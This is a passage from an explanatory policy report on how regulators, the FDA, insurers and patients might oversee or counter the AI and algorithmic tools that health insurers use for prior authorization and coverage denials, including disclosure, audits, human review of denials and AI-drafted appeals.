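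A simple model might also escape the new laws. The prior authorization laws in Arizona, Maryland and Nebraska cover only AI-based tools, according to MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026). MACPAC advises Congress on Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes. An insurer in those states might avoid a disclosure duty by switching to a scorecard. Doctors' and patients' representatives told MACPAC that they wanted a definition broad enough to include fixed rules, while others feared that such a definition would overregulate basic tools.

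### Showing regulators how a tool performs

A patient can check the facts about herself, but she needs figures for many patients, not just one forecast, to tell whether a model is usually right. Mello and colleagues recommend that regulators require insurers to report which tools they used, how they applied them and what results the tools produced. They make this recommendation in *The AI Arms Race in Health Insurance Utilization Review*, published in Health Affairs in January 2026, and in a policy brief based on it. A hypothetical report for 10,000 requests shows why the figures should be separate for each tool.

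| How the insurer handled the request | Requests | Denials | Denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tool A | 6,000 | 240 | 4% |
| With tool B | 1,000 | 320 | 32% |
| Without a tool | 3,000 | 240 | 8% |
| All requests | 10,000 | 800 | 8% |

The overall denial rate of 8% is close to the Medicare Advantage average and would attract no attention. But tool B handled a tenth of the requests and was involved in 40% of the denials, so the regulator would know to re-examine those denials first. That review should include denials nobody appealed. Tool B's share of denials alone wouldn't show that it was at fault, because the insurer may use it only for expensive care.

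Regulators rarely have such figures. None of the states that MACPAC interviewed had developed measures for judging automated tools, and some said they would probably notice automation only if it changed the overall denial figures. A patients' advocate described finding a coding error in a state's prior authorization algorithm that had led to denials for many people. This is one person's account, but it suggests that simple rules need testing too.

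Audits can also avoid the trade-secret objection, because an inspector can examine a tool in confidence and publish only the results. Four states already let regulators ask for this. Even without the code, an auditor could enter the same invented patient twice and change only her neighborhood. If the forecast fell from 18 days to 15, the insurer should explain why. One state official told MACPAC that AI can't be audited like traditional prior authorization because it is a black box. That is true of an audit that follows each step of the reasoning, but an auditor can still test how the inputs affect the output.

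Cost is a more serious objection. One large insurer has adopted about 1,000 AI tools, which Mello and colleagues think makes meaningful oversight unrealistic. They want insurers to apply the closest scrutiny to tools that could wrongly signal that a request doesn't qualify. They also recommend that:

- insurers and hospitals vet tools before adopting them and monitor them afterwards
- the monitoring cover bias and invented facts as well as speed and denial rates
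- staff learn where the tools tend to fail

At Stanford's own hospitals, the researchers found that some employees who prepared insurance requests with generative AI had little idea how it worked.

Some states told MACPAC that they lacked the time and money to oversee automation. MACPAC therefore proposes adding questions about automated tools to reviews that states already carry out, such as the inspection of a new Medicaid plan's systems before the plan opens. It also wants states to require plans to disclose how they test their tools. Using existing reviews would keep costs down, but the outside organisations that check Medicaid plans every year don't have to assess whether denials were clinically right.

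In *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (npj Digital Medicine, 2026), Raza, Gerke and colleagues also want insurers to be more transparent about how AI tools approve or deny claims. They link this to a second aim, reducing the work that requests and appeals create for doctors and patients. The two aims can conflict because someone has to read what insurers disclose. Reports to a regulator would burden doctors less than a longer letter about every patient.

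Raza and colleagues overstate part of the case for action. They write that the Senate investigation found significant jumps in denial rates at UnitedHealthcare, CVS and Humana after the companies used AI more. In the Senate figures for post-acute care, only UnitedHealthcare's rate rose sharply between 2019 and 2022, and the Senate staff found no evidence that predictive software had raised Humana's.

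They also give an example of pressure that doesn't depend on regulators. HealthPartners, a Minnesota health care organisation, announced that it would stop accepting UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans in 2025 because the insurer's denial rate was ten times that of other insurers. The two later reached an agreement. Hospitals work with many insurers and can compare their denial rates, so they could publish useful figures without waiting for a new law. Their figures would need checking, because hospitals lose money when insurers refuse to pay.

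### Review by the Food and Drug Administration

Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, proposes in *Regulating Healthcare Coverage Algorithms* (Oliva, 2025) that the FDA test coverage tools before insurers use them and monitor them afterwards, as it does with some medical software. Companies protect these tools as trade secrets, which keeps independent researchers from checking them, according to *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care*, The Regulatory Review's summary of her argument. The FDA employs medical experts who could check them instead. Its review would also apply nationwide, so it could reach the self-funded employer plans that state laws mostly don't cover.

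It isn't clear that the FDA has this power. The legal definition of a medical device covers products intended for use in diagnosing or treating disease, and an insurer can say that its software only helps decide who pays. Oliva acknowledges in *AI & Health Insurance* that Congress also narrowed the agency's authority over software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. That law exempts software for the administrative support of a health care facility, and its examples include determining eligibility for benefits and using past claims to predict how much care people will use. An insurer is not a health care facility, but these examples are close to what coverage software does.

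Oliva suggests two solutions. The FDA could interpret a tool's "intended use" to include controlling access to treatment, or Congress could amend the law to apply explicitly to coverage software. The first would probably raise the same dispute as the lawsuits. UnitedHealth says the purpose of nH Predict is to plan discharges, so the agency would have to show that the company also intended it to control access to treatment. An amendment would be safer, but Congress would have to be persuaded to pass it.

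Even with clear authority, the FDA would have to decide what counts as accurate. If it compared predicted stays with actual ones, a model could pass even if many of those stays had ended too early. If it tested only the average for a group, a model could pass even though staff who treated its forecasts as deadlines would cut off many patients too soon. The agency would therefore have to review the instructions for using a tool as well as the tool's predictions.

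Oliva lists preemption and reduced liability among the effects of FDA oversight. Both could make oversight more acceptable to insurers, but they could also take away state-law claims from patients who have few left.

### Tools that may approve but not deny

Another group of proposals would restrict what a tool may do rather than reveal how it works. The most popular would let software approve requests but leave every denial to a person. It is attractive because a mistaken approval by software makes the insurer pay for care it didn't have to cover, while a mistaken denial may leave a sick patient without care, and she probably won't appeal.

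Since insurers approve more than nine in ten requests in Medicare Advantage, automatic approval could also spare many patients a wait. Software vendors have reported a median approval time of 29 seconds in some cases, according to MACPAC. The states and plans that told MACPAC they used automation for decisions said that it only approved requests or referred them to a clinician, except in one state that also automated administrative denials. That state's system denied requests for reasons such as missing information and sent the doctor instructions for resubmitting.

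But some requests the software doesn't approve will end in denials. Former EviCore employees said the company could raise its approval threshold to send more requests to reviewers, and reviewers may take a referral as a hint to deny. To counter this, Mello and colleagues would require insurers to attest that a medical professional assesses complex requests without an AI-written summary of the file or a recommendation to deny. This is stricter than the usual promise of human review because it restricts what the reviewer sees first, but insurers could still set the threshold where they chose.

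An insurer could test whether reviewers treat a referral as a hint to deny by mixing in some requests that the software had already approved. Suppose the software approves 700 of 1,000 requests and refers the other 300, and the insurer adds 50 of the approved requests to the reviewers' pile without marking them. Those 50 patients would get their care immediately, whatever the reviewers decided. If the reviewers would have denied 15 of them, an independent clinician could judge whether the software had approved too readily or the reviewers had been too strict.

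Partial approvals are another way for a tool to refuse care without formally denying it. If a doctor requests 30 days in a nursing facility and the software approves 17, the insurer might count the request as approved, even though the patient would face a review on day 17. MACPAC recommends requiring a person with suitable expertise to authorize any decision to give a Medicaid patient less than her doctor requested. If Medicare applied the same principle to the length of each approval, insurers could no longer set the review date by a forecast alone. Insurers would also have to employ more reviewers, because plans commonly approve a stay in stages.

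The main objection to thorough human review is that it slows decisions down. One Medicaid plan told MACPAC that federal rules might hold back tools it needed to meet decision deadlines. Mello and colleagues accept that their proposal would save less time. But automatic approvals free up time that insurers could spend on the remaining cases. At four minutes per request, the figure on Cigna's dashboards, reviewing 1,000 requests takes about 67 hours. If software approves 700 of them, reviewers could spend 12 minutes on each of the other 300 and finish in 60 hours.

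### Whether the model matters most

Ziegler thinks regulators pay too much attention to procedure. Patients are concerned with getting the care they need, and insurers accused of letting algorithms decide already say that a human reviews every denial. She argues that CMS should instead track wrongful denials at each plan, penalize them and help more people appeal. These measures would apply to all wrongful denials, including the many that don't involve AI.

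Insurers already report their total requests, denials and reversals to CMS, but they don't have to give the reasons for denials or break the figures down by type of service. They can also combine figures from several plans that serve different groups of people. CMS has resisted asking for more data, partly because it worries about overloading patients with information they can't use. Ziegler replies that CMS could add a few figures to the website where people compare Medicare plans, or leave the job to outside groups. A New York legal aid organisation has already turned government data on long-term care plans into interactive charts.

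She expects published figures to improve insurers' behavior even before anyone acts on them, because people take more care when they know someone is watching. Insurers with bad figures might also lose members, but this could backfire. People who expect to need a nursing home would be the first to avoid a plan that often refuses to cover one, so its remaining members would be healthier. Medicare adjusts its payments for members' health, but if the adjustment were too small, the plan might profit from losing sicker members.

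Ziegler is right that a good outcome matters more than a transparent model. A regulator who could reliably identify wrongful denials would have little need to examine how nH Predict works. But when denials rise, someone still has to find the cause, and the figures for each tool would help. Neither kind of figure would change an insurer's incentive to deny care when it receives a fixed payment, so penalties would have to exceed what it saves through denials.

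### Appeals written by AI

Patients and hospitals can use AI to contest denials without waiting for insurers to disclose anything. Free tools such as Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health turn a patient's uploaded denial letter into a draft appeal that cites relevant rules, according to Slashdot's *AI Arms Race Emerging Between Patients and Health Insurers*, which summarises a PBS television report. Hospitals can use similar software to pull evidence from a patient's record and predict which denials they are most likely to overturn.

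The clearest evidence so far is about speed. MACPAC cites a case study in which generative AI cut the time needed to draft a request for orthopedic surgery from one or two hours to ten minutes. Drafting an appeal is much the same work. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey that Ziegler cites, 55% of doctors gave a lack of staff or time as a reason for not appealing, so faster drafting could lead to more appeals.

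Evidence that AI-written appeals succeed more often is much harder to find, and success rates alone could mislead. Insurers already reverse about 81% of appealed Medicare Advantage denials at least in part, so a company that advertised an 80% success rate for its letters would have shown no improvement.

The letters could still help by leading more people to appeal. For every 100 denials in 2024, patients and doctors filed about 11.5 appeals and won about nine. If AI doubled the number of appeals to 23 and the success rate fell to 60% because more of the cases were weak, patients and doctors would win about 14.

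A draft can also contain an invented rule or a wrong fact about the patient, and someone who is ill and short of time may not catch it. For a patient about to lose coverage in a nursing facility, meeting the deadline matters more than the letter. She has to appeal before she gets the detailed reasons, so the software would have little to work with at first. It would be more useful once the reasons arrived, especially if they included the forecast and the facts behind it.

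Insurers may respond by automating their side as well. Mello and colleagues warn that tools that predict which appeals will succeed can learn from an insurer's past behavior. If an insurer has wrongly rejected most appeals for a certain kind of care, such a tool will discourage hospitals from appealing, and the insurer will face fewer challenges to the denials that most need to be challenged.
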